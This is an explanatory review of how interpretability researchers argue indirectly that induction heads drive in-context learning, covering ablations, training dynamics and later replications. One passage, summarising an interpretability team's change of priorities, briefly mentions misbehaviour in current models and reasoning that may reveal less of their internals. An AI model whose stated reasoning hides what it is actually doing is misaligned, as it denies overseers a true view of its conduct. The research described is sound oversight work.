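# Indirect evidence for mechanisms in large neural networks: training dynamics, perturbation and the comparison with neuroscience

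## Why researchers argue indirectly about what a large network computes

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure sets the weights during training, so a network's developers can know how they trained it and how well it performs without knowing how it gets from a question to an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find the mechanism, meaning the parts of a network and the steps by which they produce a behaviour.

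Researchers have read mechanisms directly from the weights of very small networks, but they can rarely do this with large ones, so they argue from partial evidence. They watch structures form during training, alter the training, switch off parts of the finished network and study a few chosen parts closely, much as neuroscientists learn about the brain from development, injury and single neurons. The best-documented case concerns the role of one type of component, the induction head, in how language models use the text in their prompt.

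### Inside a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A transformer has a stack of layers between its input and output, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 of them.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer architecture in terms that suit the search for mechanisms. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer takes in the vector at each position, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total, which is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, is called the residual stream. Layers affect one another only through this stream, which has hundreds of dimensions in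 small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has an attention half and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) half. The attention half consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, a head adds $\sum_j A_{i,j} W_O W_V x_j$ to position $i$. The weights $A_{i,j}$ determine where the head copies from (researchers say it "attends to" the positions with large weights), and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and in what form. The MLP works on each position separately. It contains neurons, each of which computes a single number from the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and contributes to what the layer writes back. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

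Training lowers a network's loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats, and certainty in the right token gives a loss of zero. Each training step computes the average loss on a batch of text and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Developers usually save copies of the network along the way, called checkpoints, which let researchers study its development later. Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, was trained for 143,000 steps. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) followed the attention heads of seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints each.

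### Reading a mechanism from the weights

Elhage and colleagues compared their goal to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. Once the attention weights in such a model are fixed, the rest of the computation is multiplication by known matrices, so researchers can multiply the matrices along each path from an input token to an output prediction.

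The shortest route bypasses every head and can be written as a single table, $W_U W_E$, the product of the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns vectors back into token scores. Its entries show how much each token raises the score of each possible next token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A route through one head gives two tables. One shows which earlier token the head attends to from the current token, and the other shows how that earlier token then affects the prediction. Together, they can be read as rules, such as raising the score of "mind" when "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in". The tables also explain errors that would be baffling if we saw only the network's outputs. Because the two tables are separate, a head that raises the scores of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also has to raise those of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at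 mind".

This is about as good as explanations of networks get, but it still has limits. With a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, one such table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand the one-layer model as one might understand a giant linear regression, with no mystery left about the algorithm but far too much of it to hold in one's head.

The method breaks down in a large model, partly because of the number of layers. If a model has two layers of twelve heads, there are thirteen ways through each layer (through one of the heads or past them all), which makes 169 routes. In the two-layer models, the routes through two heads in a row turned out to matter little. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights has 32 layers of 32 heads. The same count gives 33 to the power of 32, or roughly 4 × 10⁴⁸ routes, and there is no guarantee that the long ones are negligible.

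That figure leaves out the MLPs, whose nonlinear neurons prevent the matrices from being multiplied together. Elhage and colleagues reported much less success with MLPs and called this a major weakness of their work. Networks also spread a computation over many parts. One head may have a weight of zero for some job only because another head already does it, so either head's weights are misleading when examined alone. The residual stream also has to carry the output of far more neurons than it has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber those dimensions by about a hundred to one.

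Five years of further work have not produced a complete account of a large model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the interpretability team at Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues did their work, has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult to achieve. Over the past year the team has turned to research that can help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and a concern that the models' written reasoning will reveal less and less of what happens inside them. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues.

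Some newer tools don't trace circuits at all. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. An auditor can learn from these descriptions what information is present at some point in the network, but not how the network produced that information or how it uses it.

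Cammarata dissents in the recent *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% still lack an explanation. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as "one job". If he is right, individual neurons are much easier to study than most of the field assumed, but researchers would still have to explain how thousands of them produce a behaviour together.

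### The induction head

The mechanism at the centre of the best-documented indirect case comes from those two-layer models. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and treat each word as one token. A model with a working induction head gives "sat" a raised probability as the next word. Two heads in different layers bring this about:

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from every position to the one just before it and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at "sat" now contains, besides "sat" itself, the information that "cat" came before.
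2. At the second "cat", the induction head compares the current token with the information that the previous-token head has added at earlier positions. The match is at "sat", so the head attends to "sat" and not to the first "cat". This is prefix matching.
3. The induction head's output raises the score of the token it attends to, here "sat". This is copying.

If the text continues with "sat", the same procedure favours "on", and so forth through the sentence. The general pattern is [A][B] … [A] → [B] for any A and B, so the head doesn't depend on a memorised table of common word pairs. A single-layer model can't do this, because step 2 uses the output of step 1.

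*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour so that the definition can be applied to large models, where analysing the weights gets much more complicated. A head qualifies if it shows prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The tokens are random because in ordinary prose a head could attend to "sat" merely as a plausible word after "cat", regardless of what came earlier in the text. Heads meet the two conditions to varying degrees, though some score far above chance.

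Yin and Steinhardt give each attention head an induction score between 0 and 1. They feed a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. For each token in the second run, they measure how much of the head's attention falls on the token that followed its first occurrence. They then average the results over 1,000 such sequences. The score measures only where the head attends, so it tests for prefix matching but not copying.

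"Induction head" refers to a known circuit in a two-layer model, but in a large model it refers to any head that passes a behavioural test. Researchers need separate evidence to show whether such a head works by the same steps as that circuit, or does anything else.

### In-context learning and its two measures

In-context learning happens when the text in a prompt improves a model's predictions without changing its weights. For example, a model whose prompt contains three English words with their French translations may translate a fourth.

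Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. In Yin and Steinhardt's version, each prompt contains ten input–output pairs that demonstrate a task, followed by a new input for which the model must supply the output. They averaged accuracy over 19 tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

Token-loss difference ignores tasks and uses ordinary text. Later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones, because more of the text is available, and the size of that gain indicates how much the model gets out of its context:

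token-loss difference = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

Olsson and colleagues chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. The 500th token is near the end of the 512 that their models could take in, and by the 50th, the language and type of document are already clear. They defined the in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign, so that a larger number means more in-context learning, and gave the quantity the more neutral name. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the difference settled at about 0.4 nats, which means that the geometric mean probability of the right token was about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

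Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, and they expected it to track few-shot performance on average. They noted as a drawback that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour. The two measures might diverge for good reasons. Names and phrases often recur in ordinary text, and a head that copies literally will lower the loss on those. In a translation prompt, the French word the model needs has usually not appeared, so literal copying can't supply it. Token-loss difference also stays the same if a model improves equally at both positions.

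Yin and Steinhardt found that, in all but the smallest of their models, switching off induction heads worsened token-loss difference more than switching off function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact code for the task shown in the prompt. Few-shot accuracy suffered more when they switched off function-vector heads. They concluded that the two metrics "measure two very different things". The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning could therefore be about either metric, and evidence for one version of the claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

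### The indirect strategy

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads, including heads that match and copy similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They couldn't establish this by multiplying out matrices, so they proposed to observe and disturb the learning process and use the results to build an "indirect case for what might be happening mechanistically inside the network". Their paper offers six indirect arguments, which are causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

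They likened the approach to neuroscience and named four of its methods. Neuroscientists can follow the brain's development over time, as interpretability researchers can follow a model's through a series of checkpoints. Studying patients with an injury to one brain region is like disabling a head in a trained model, a procedure known as ablation. Neuroscientists also perturb brain function in animals, much as interpretability researchers change a model's architecture or training and observe the effects. Finally, recording from a small number of relevant neurons corresponds to picking out a few units (neurons, heads or directions in the space of internal vectors) and finding out what they respond to. The analogy is loose, particularly for ablation, which resembles an experiment on an animal at least as much as an injury to a patient.

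Olsson and colleagues expected indirect evidence to become common in interpretability and wanted researchers to report it even when it fell short of proof. It can fall short in several ways. A structure and a behaviour may appear at the same time because a confound produces both. A network may need a structure to learn something but have no use for it afterwards. After an ablation, other components may compensate for the missing part and hide its importance. A unit may respond strongly to some kind of input even though the rest of the network doesn't use its response. Researchers try to collect more than one kind of evidence because each helps answer a different question.

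| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Watching training | Measure a structure and a behaviour at successive checkpoints | Does the structure appear together with the behaviour? |
| Changing training | Alter the data, loss, architecture or activations while the network learns | Does the network need the structure in order to learn the behaviour? |
| Ablation | Remove or overwrite a component's output in the trained network | Does the finished network need the component now? |
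| Studying selected units | Record a unit's activity across many inputs | What does the unit respond to? |

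## The 2022 case that induction heads drive in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues argued for a weaker claim, that induction heads contribute some of a model's in-context learning, and a stronger one, that they account for most of it. A head that only helps with repeated names would satisfy the weaker claim, but that would not be enough to call it the mechanism of in-context learning.

They assessed both versions for small attention-only models, small models with MLPs, and large models, making six claims in all. For each of their six arguments, they published a table grading how well the argument supported each claim and with what kind of evidence, such as "medium, correlational" or "strong, causal", leaving some cells empty. In what follows, in-context learning means token-loss difference unless stated otherwise, because that is what they measured.

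### The models and the measurements

The evidence came from 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers of twelve heads and trained on about 10 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 50 steps, for 200 per model. The six "full-scale" models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion. Each had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, most of them at double the previous step number. The rest were small models trained only on internet books, plus a few for an experiment with a modified architecture. Models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order, so the 34 runs were not fully independent.

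At each checkpoint, the team scored attention heads on prefix matching and copying, the two properties that define an induction head. For prefix matching, they repeated a run of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much each head attended from a token to the tokens that had followed its earlier occurrences. For copying, they measured how much a head raised the score of the token it attended to, relative to the other tokens in the sequence, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures computed directly from the weights, but the team reported no such check for the full-scale models.

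A loss curve averages over thousands of tokens, so it doesn't show which predictions a model is getting better at. They therefore also used per-token loss analysis. They picked 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and recorded every checkpoint's loss on each one. The resulting list of 10,000 numbers describes a checkpoint's predictions regardless of its size or weights, so checkpoints from different models can be plotted together. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which these lists differ most, and plotting the first two shows each model's training as a path across a plane.

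### Induction heads and in-context learning appear together

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning jumped early in training. It stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion and then held steady. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss also fell faster for a while, producing a bump in the loss curve, and the path across the plane of per-token losses turned sharply. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes. The team called the transition a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

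They compared the model's predictions on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel before and after the phase change. Most of the differences involved repetition. The model got much better at predicting the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys", a phrase that comes up several times. It got worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The mistake is more informative than the improvement because a copying mechanism would make it, while a model that had simply become better at English would have no obvious reason to do worse on a new surname. Still, this is one paragraph, and the team presented it as an anecdote.

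A scheduled change in the training settings might have caused all the changes at once. The team found that the timing did not match the schedule, and small models trained on the books dataset went through the same phase change. The small models are slightly weaker evidence, though, because the paper puts their phase change at 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate did not reach its full value until 1.5 billion.

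Over 75% of the final in-context learning formed in the window (which implies a starting level below 0.1 nats), but Olsson and colleagues gave several reasons not to credit induction heads with that share. For the large models, the time resolution is poor. Four of the six have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one of these falls inside the window, so two changes a billion tokens apart could look simultaneous.

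Induction heads and the gain in in-context learning may also share a cause. An induction head needs one layer to build on the output of another. If the phase change is when a network first learns to do this, other multi-layer mechanisms may form at the same time and produce part of the gain.

The model keeps changing after the window, even though the score stays flat. Its loss at the 50th token continues to fall, so it must make increasingly difficult gains later in the text to maintain a gap of 0.4 nats, perhaps through new mechanisms. The team therefore considered the argument stronger during the phase change than at the end of training.

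Later work helps explain why models of such different sizes changed at about the same time. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the batch size (the number of text sequences per training step) and the context size (the length of each sequence). These two sizes predicted when induction heads formed in models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. The 2022 models shared a context size and, that early in training, all took in about a million tokens per step, so similar timing was to be expected. If induction heads had formed at widely different times, and in-context learning had improved with them each time, it would have been much harder to attribute the improvement to something else about that stage of training.

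The team graded this argument "medium, correlational" for all six claims.

### Moving the phase change

To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning, the team changed the architecture so that the heads could form more easily, and predicted how in-context learning would change.

An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position up to and including the current one. It attends most to the position whose key best matches the query. For an induction head to find "sat" in "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the key at "sat" must contain information about the previous token, "cat", which normally only an earlier layer can supply.

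The "smeared key" architecture provides the information without an earlier layer. For each head $h$, it replaces the key at position $j$ with a mixture of that key and the one before:

$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

$\alpha^h$ is a single number that the network learns, and the function $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. At 1, the head works as usual. At lower values, the key at "sat" is partly the key of "cat", so a single layer can find the match.

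If induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If they are only one of several major contributors, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time.

One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, while ordinary one-layer models trained the same way did not. Two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier than ordinary two-layer models. The paper extends this second finding to "two-layer and larger" models, but it presents smeared-key models with only one or two layers.

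For small models, this result answers two objections to the timing evidence. The training schedule was the same with and without smeared keys, so it can't explain why the phase change moved. A one-layer model has no earlier layer to build on, so learning to combine layers can't explain its improvement. The experiment is weaker evidence that induction heads in particular are responsible, because smeared keys let a head use the preceding token for any purpose, and other uses might contribute to the gain.

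Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning. They allowed that larger models might use additional mechanisms and that any model might switch mechanisms later in training. For both versions of the claim, they graded the evidence "medium, interventional" for both kinds of small model and "weak, interventional" for large ones.

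### Switching off heads in small models

The team considered ablations by far their strongest evidence for the models they ablated. They removed one head at a time by setting its output to zero, then measured the loss on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each. They ran more than 50,000 ablations across the heads and checkpoints of the small models.

A head can influence later heads by changing what they copy or where they attend, and the main results cover only the influence on what they copy. The team ran each model once and saved every head's attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the attention weights fixed at their saved values. A previous-token head contributes to the induction circuit by changing where the induction head attends. Zeroing it this way leaves that contribution intact, so the effect of the whole circuit is attributed to the induction head.

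The ablation results are easy to interpret in attention-only models. Once the attention weights are fixed, token scores are a sum of contributions from the different routes through the network (apart from a final rescaling), and ablating a head subtracts every contribution that passes through it. The route that bypasses all the heads depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. Almost all of it came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

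The team also used the per-token losses to test whether ablation reverses the phase change. They measured how a model's 10,000 losses shifted over the window and found that removing an induction head moved the losses in the opposite direction.

Removing most of the other heads increased in-context learning, measured as the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. This is probably because some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from earlier text. If an ablation damages the general prediction, earlier text helps more, so the gap widens even though the model has got worse.

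A few results remained unexplained. One six-layer attention-only model developed a head late in training that was not an induction head, yet the effect of removing it also resembled undoing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head had the opposite of the expected effect on in-context learning.

MLPs generally make ablations harder to interpret, because contributions no longer simply add up. Removing a head might push an MLP's neurons out of their normal range and cause damage unrelated to the head's function. Or an MLP might use two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing one at a time would hide the importance of both. For attention-only models, the team graded the evidence "strong, causal" both for the claim that induction heads drive some in-context learning and for the claim that they drive most of it. For small models with MLPs, they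 kept that grade for "some" but lowered it to "medium, causal" for "most".

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" includes no ablations of the full-scale models. The compute needed to ablate every head grows roughly as the number of weights to the power of 1.33, so testing a model a thousand times larger takes about ten thousand times as much compute. The most direct test is therefore missing for the models that the hypothesis was mainly about.

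### Heads that copy and also translate

Literal copying can't produce a translation, so the hypothesis depends on induction heads that also match and copy similar tokens. The team therefore searched their 13-billion-parameter model for heads that passed the test on random tokens and also showed more abstract behaviour.

The team's example of a head that copies literally scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. Another head scored 0.85 and 0.20. The team observed this second head on one sentence written in English, French and German. As the model read the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that corresponded to what came next, even when the word order changed. It raised the scores of the correct translations overall, but unevenly. The team guessed that later layers process the head's output further, which would also fit its low copying score.

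The pattern-matching head scored 0.94 and 0.69. Each line of its test text had a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, then a digit that labelled the combination of categories. For example, "June grape" was labelled 1 and "blue pear" was labelled 3. To find the right digit, a model needs an earlier line of the same type, which may share no words with the current one. The head put about 65% of its attention on correct positions, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier lines, which were a random mix of four types.

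Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as "plausibility", and only for large models. A few hand-picked heads can show that such behaviour exists, but not how common it is. Without ablations, nobody could tell whether the model needed these heads for either translation or pattern matching.

Calling them induction heads is also a problem. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that a head's behaviour on random tokens is a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary text. Random tokens contain no meaning or grammar, so a head that normally does something complicated may only do induction on them because nothing else helps. The 2022 paper similarly suggests that literal copying might be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as "translating" English into English is copying. Either way, showing that such heads drive in-context learning in a large model would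 locate the mechanism without explaining how it works.

### Reasoning from the known circuit

The fifth argument is based on how the circuit works. An induction head searches earlier text for a match and should find one more often when there is more text to search, so predictions should improve later in the text. Any working induction head should therefore contribute something to this improvement.

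The team could go further in the two-layer attention-only model because they had already worked out the circuit from the weights. They saw no serious alternative to it. The only other candidates were simpler copying heads, which raise the scores of tokens that occurred earlier without checking what came before them. One-layer models also have these heads but don't show the large improvement.

The team graded the argument as stronger evidence that induction heads drive some in-context learning than that they drive most of it, since knowing how the heads work does not show how much they contribute. For "some", the grade was "strong, mechanistic" in both kinds of small model and "medium, mechanistic" in large ones. For "most", it was "weak, mechanistic" in small attention-only models, and the team gave no grade for the other models.

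Even in two-layer models, the simple account of the circuit is incomplete. In a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a replication. His group replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much less damage this did than ablating the head. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches of the form [A][B] … [A], and to the first token when there was no match, avoided about 65%. Also including matches on two preceding tokens added another 10 percentage points, which leaves about a quarter of the damage unexplained.

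Different circuits can also produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, the team saw evidence of a second kind of induction circuit, which the random-token test can't distinguish from the first. In this circuit, the earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there.

### Extending the case to large models

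The final argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Models of all sizes with more than one layer went through a phase change, and they had similar amounts of in-context learning to one another before the change and again after it. All of them formed induction heads and followed similar paths across the plane of per-token losses. The team asked why, if the mechanism changes somewhere between two layers and forty, the measurements show no sign of it. They graded this argument as "analogy".

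The force of that question depends on whether the measurements could have revealed a change, and token-loss difference probably couldn't. It settles near 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one, and the team found that choosing other positions in the text made little difference. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens, so subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th removes most of that lead. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two models work in the same way.

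Some of the paper's other data vary with model size. In the small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, but in the 24- and 40-layer models most of them form in the first half of the network. Models with more than 16 layers also contain a few heads that match prefixes but lower the score of the token they attend to. These differences make large models look less like scaled-up versions of small ones, but they don't refute the extrapolation.

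The alternative the team found most compelling is that large models could contain other mechanisms that combine heads across layers. If these also form during the phase change, they could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. The smeared-key experiment has little bearing on this possibility because it showed only what one- and two-layer models can do.

### The overall grades

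The team then summarised the strongest evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. In small attention-only models, the evidence for both claims was strong and causal. In small models with MLPs, the causal evidence was strong for "some" and medium for "most". In large models, the evidence for both was medium, but it was correlational and mechanistic for "some" and only correlational for "most".

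"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its overall case as relatively strong but not conclusive. It rates the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium", which looks generous. That claim rests mainly on the timing evidence, which is thinnest for those models, and on a measure that barely changes with model size.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports a pilot study that compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the strength of the methods behind them. The study used Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has questions about association at the bottom, questions about intervention in the middle, and questions about what would have happened otherwise at the top. By that standard, "induction heads drive in-context learning in large models" is a claim about intervention,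 but the evidence for it is mostly about association. The mismatch is easy to see because the 2022 paper graded the strength of its evidence.

### What later work could test

The case led to predictions that could be tested in other models. The most obvious is that removing induction heads from a large model should destroy most of its in-context learning, including its few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, in models with up to 7 billion weights, did not support the prediction for few-shot accuracy.

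If a network needs induction heads to acquire in-context learning in general, discouraging it from learning to copy during training should impede in-context learning on tasks that don't involve copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) suppressed copying during training and found that models still learned from prompts that did not contain the answer.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that literal copying and translation rely largely on different heads. The examples of abstract behaviour imply that the two share at least some heads, so damage to the copying heads should also impair translation. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues ablated the heads that copy individual tokens, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

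Following individual heads after the phase change can test whether the mechanism stays the same while the score is flat. If it does, induction heads should keep their role for the rest of training. Yin and Steinhardt found that some induction heads instead turned into function-vector heads later in training, as their induction scores fell.

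## Watching training: what it shows when two things appear together

If a structure produces a behaviour, the two should develop together. To check this, researchers score both at each training checkpoint and compare when each score changes suddenly. The method needs only the checkpoints and the two scores, so researchers can use it on models too large to ablate thoroughly.

### Finding the moment of change

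Researchers can judge the timing from a graph, but they can also compute it. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use a formula that compares how much a score $f$ changes just after a moment $t$ with how much it changed just before:

$$\text{break}(f) = \arg\max_t \big(\,[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]\,\big)$$

The break is the moment at which this difference is greatest. In the invented series below, $\Delta$ is 1,000 steps.

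| Step | Induction score | After minus before | Token-loss difference (nats) | After minus before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | – | 0.05 | – |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 4,000 | 0.06 | **0.32** | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.13 | **0.17** |
| 6,000 | 0.75 | −0.30 | 0.33 | −0.14 |
| 7,000 | 0.80 | −0.04 | 0.39 | −0.05 |
| 8,000 | 0.81 | – | 0.40 | – |

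The induction score starts to rise sharply at step 4,000, gaining 0.02 in the interval before and 0.34 in the interval after. In-context learning starts to improve sharply one checkpoint later. This order counts against better in-context learning having produced the induction heads. It fits the heads having produced the improvement, but it would also fit a third factor that affected the heads first.

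For a quantity that falls suddenly, such as loss, the fall starts where the difference is most negative. The formula returns a training step for any curve, even one that rises steadily with a little noise, so the size of the break matters as well as its timing.

### What an average loss curve hides

The loss curve of a language model is smooth for most of training. Kangaslahti and colleagues argue that this is largely an effect of averaging. If a model acquires many skills abruptly but at different times, the sudden drops in loss average out to a smooth curve.

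Researchers trained a 9-million-weight transformer to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each of 5,000 output digits every 20 steps. They then grouped digits whose losses had fallen in a similar way. The groups largely matched the digit's place in the answer, such as units or tens. No group isolated the digits that required carrying a 1, which made up at most 51% of any group. A digit with a carry depends on more than one skill, so its loss curve reflects a mixture of those skills.

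The team therefore split the loss a second time, by direction of movement. Each training step shifts all the weights, and that shift is the sum of movements along many separate directions. For a single example, the change in loss due to one direction is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. The team chose directions in which the average loss curved most sharply. When they grouped digits by their loss curves along these directions, one group was 97% carries. About 36% of the groups had a break after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened. There were no such late breaks when they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves.

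They also applied the method to a 40-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 produced at least one group that they could label with one or two parts of speech. One group contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This is weaker evidence than the addition result, because anyone can check which sums need a carry, whereas the team chose the labels for the English groups after seeing their contents.

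Kangaslahti and colleagues note that when the loss is split, two concepts learned at the same time can end up in one group. Splitting the loss therefore might not reveal whether other mechanisms formed alongside induction heads in the phase change reported in 2022.

### A model small enough to follow completely

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a task for which they could explain the whole course of training. The model receives $N$ pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and has to produce that item's label. An induction head solves the task exactly.

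Their simplified two-layer transformer has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the vectors that represent items and labels. For $D = 64$, that is about 115,000 weights. The team proved that if the weights start at zero, training can move them along only 19 directions, whatever the size of the model. The proof uses symmetries in the data. Rotating all the items, for example, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so it must also leave the average gradient unchanged, and only very regular weight matrices meet that condition.

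Only three of the 19 quantities became large, and together they form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches it, and the third copies that label to the output. When the team let only these three change, the loss fell in much the same way but slightly sooner.

The copying step develops first. Untrained attention averages over the whole context, where the right label has a weight of only about $1/N$ for $N$ pairs, so the training signal for copying is weak but present. The matching step develops next, from an even weaker signal proportional to $1/N^2$. Attention to the preceding item develops last, and quickly. The total time grows with the square of $N$, so for long contexts, doubling the number of pairs makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. Aoyama and colleagues had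 found that context size also helps predict the timing in models trained on text.

These are theorems about an idealised case. The 19-dimensional result assumes weights that start at zero, perfectly symmetrical data and gradients averaged over all possible examples. The timing result also assumes that only the three quantities can change, that the input vectors are all at right angles to each other and that the final item always matches the last pair. Text has no such regularity, and a language model learns many other things at the same time.

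### Tracking the geometry of the loss

Induction scores are useful only to researchers who already know what they are looking for. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks a general property of the network, the number of ways its weights can change without affecting the loss.

Their measure is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the region has width $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. Making $\varepsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first region a hundredfold but the second only tenfold.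 A low coefficient therefore means that many weights don't need precise values, and in that sense the model is simpler.

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in millions of dimensions, so the team estimated the coefficient by moving the weights randomly around a checkpoint and recording the average rise in loss. They did this throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million weights, and divided training into stages wherever the estimate levelled off. They looked for changes in the model within each stage.

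| Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns to predict from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | It uses token positions and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The boundaries came from a measure that contains no information about attention heads, so their rough agreement with the growth of the induction circuit is notable. But they agree only in timing, and Hoogland and colleagues say that future work should try to establish a causal connection. They also found that the coefficient fell while the previous-token heads were forming, as if the model were becoming simpler, and current theories don't explain this.

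Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later form the induction circuit were already writing to and reading from the same part of the residual stream, although neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs had changed measurably. When a structure "appears" therefore depends on whether researchers measure weights, attention or behaviour.

The order also differs from the one Muşat and colleagues derived, in which attention to the preceding item comes last. A likely reason is that attending to the previous token helps a language model with ordinary phrases even before induction heads form. In the item–label task, its only use is to support induction heads.

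### What "embryology" adds

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied the same model with a method borrowed from developmental biology. Biologists record which genes are active in each of many cells, plot cells with similar profiles close together, and watch the plot change as an embryo grows. The paper uses tokens in their contexts in place of cells.

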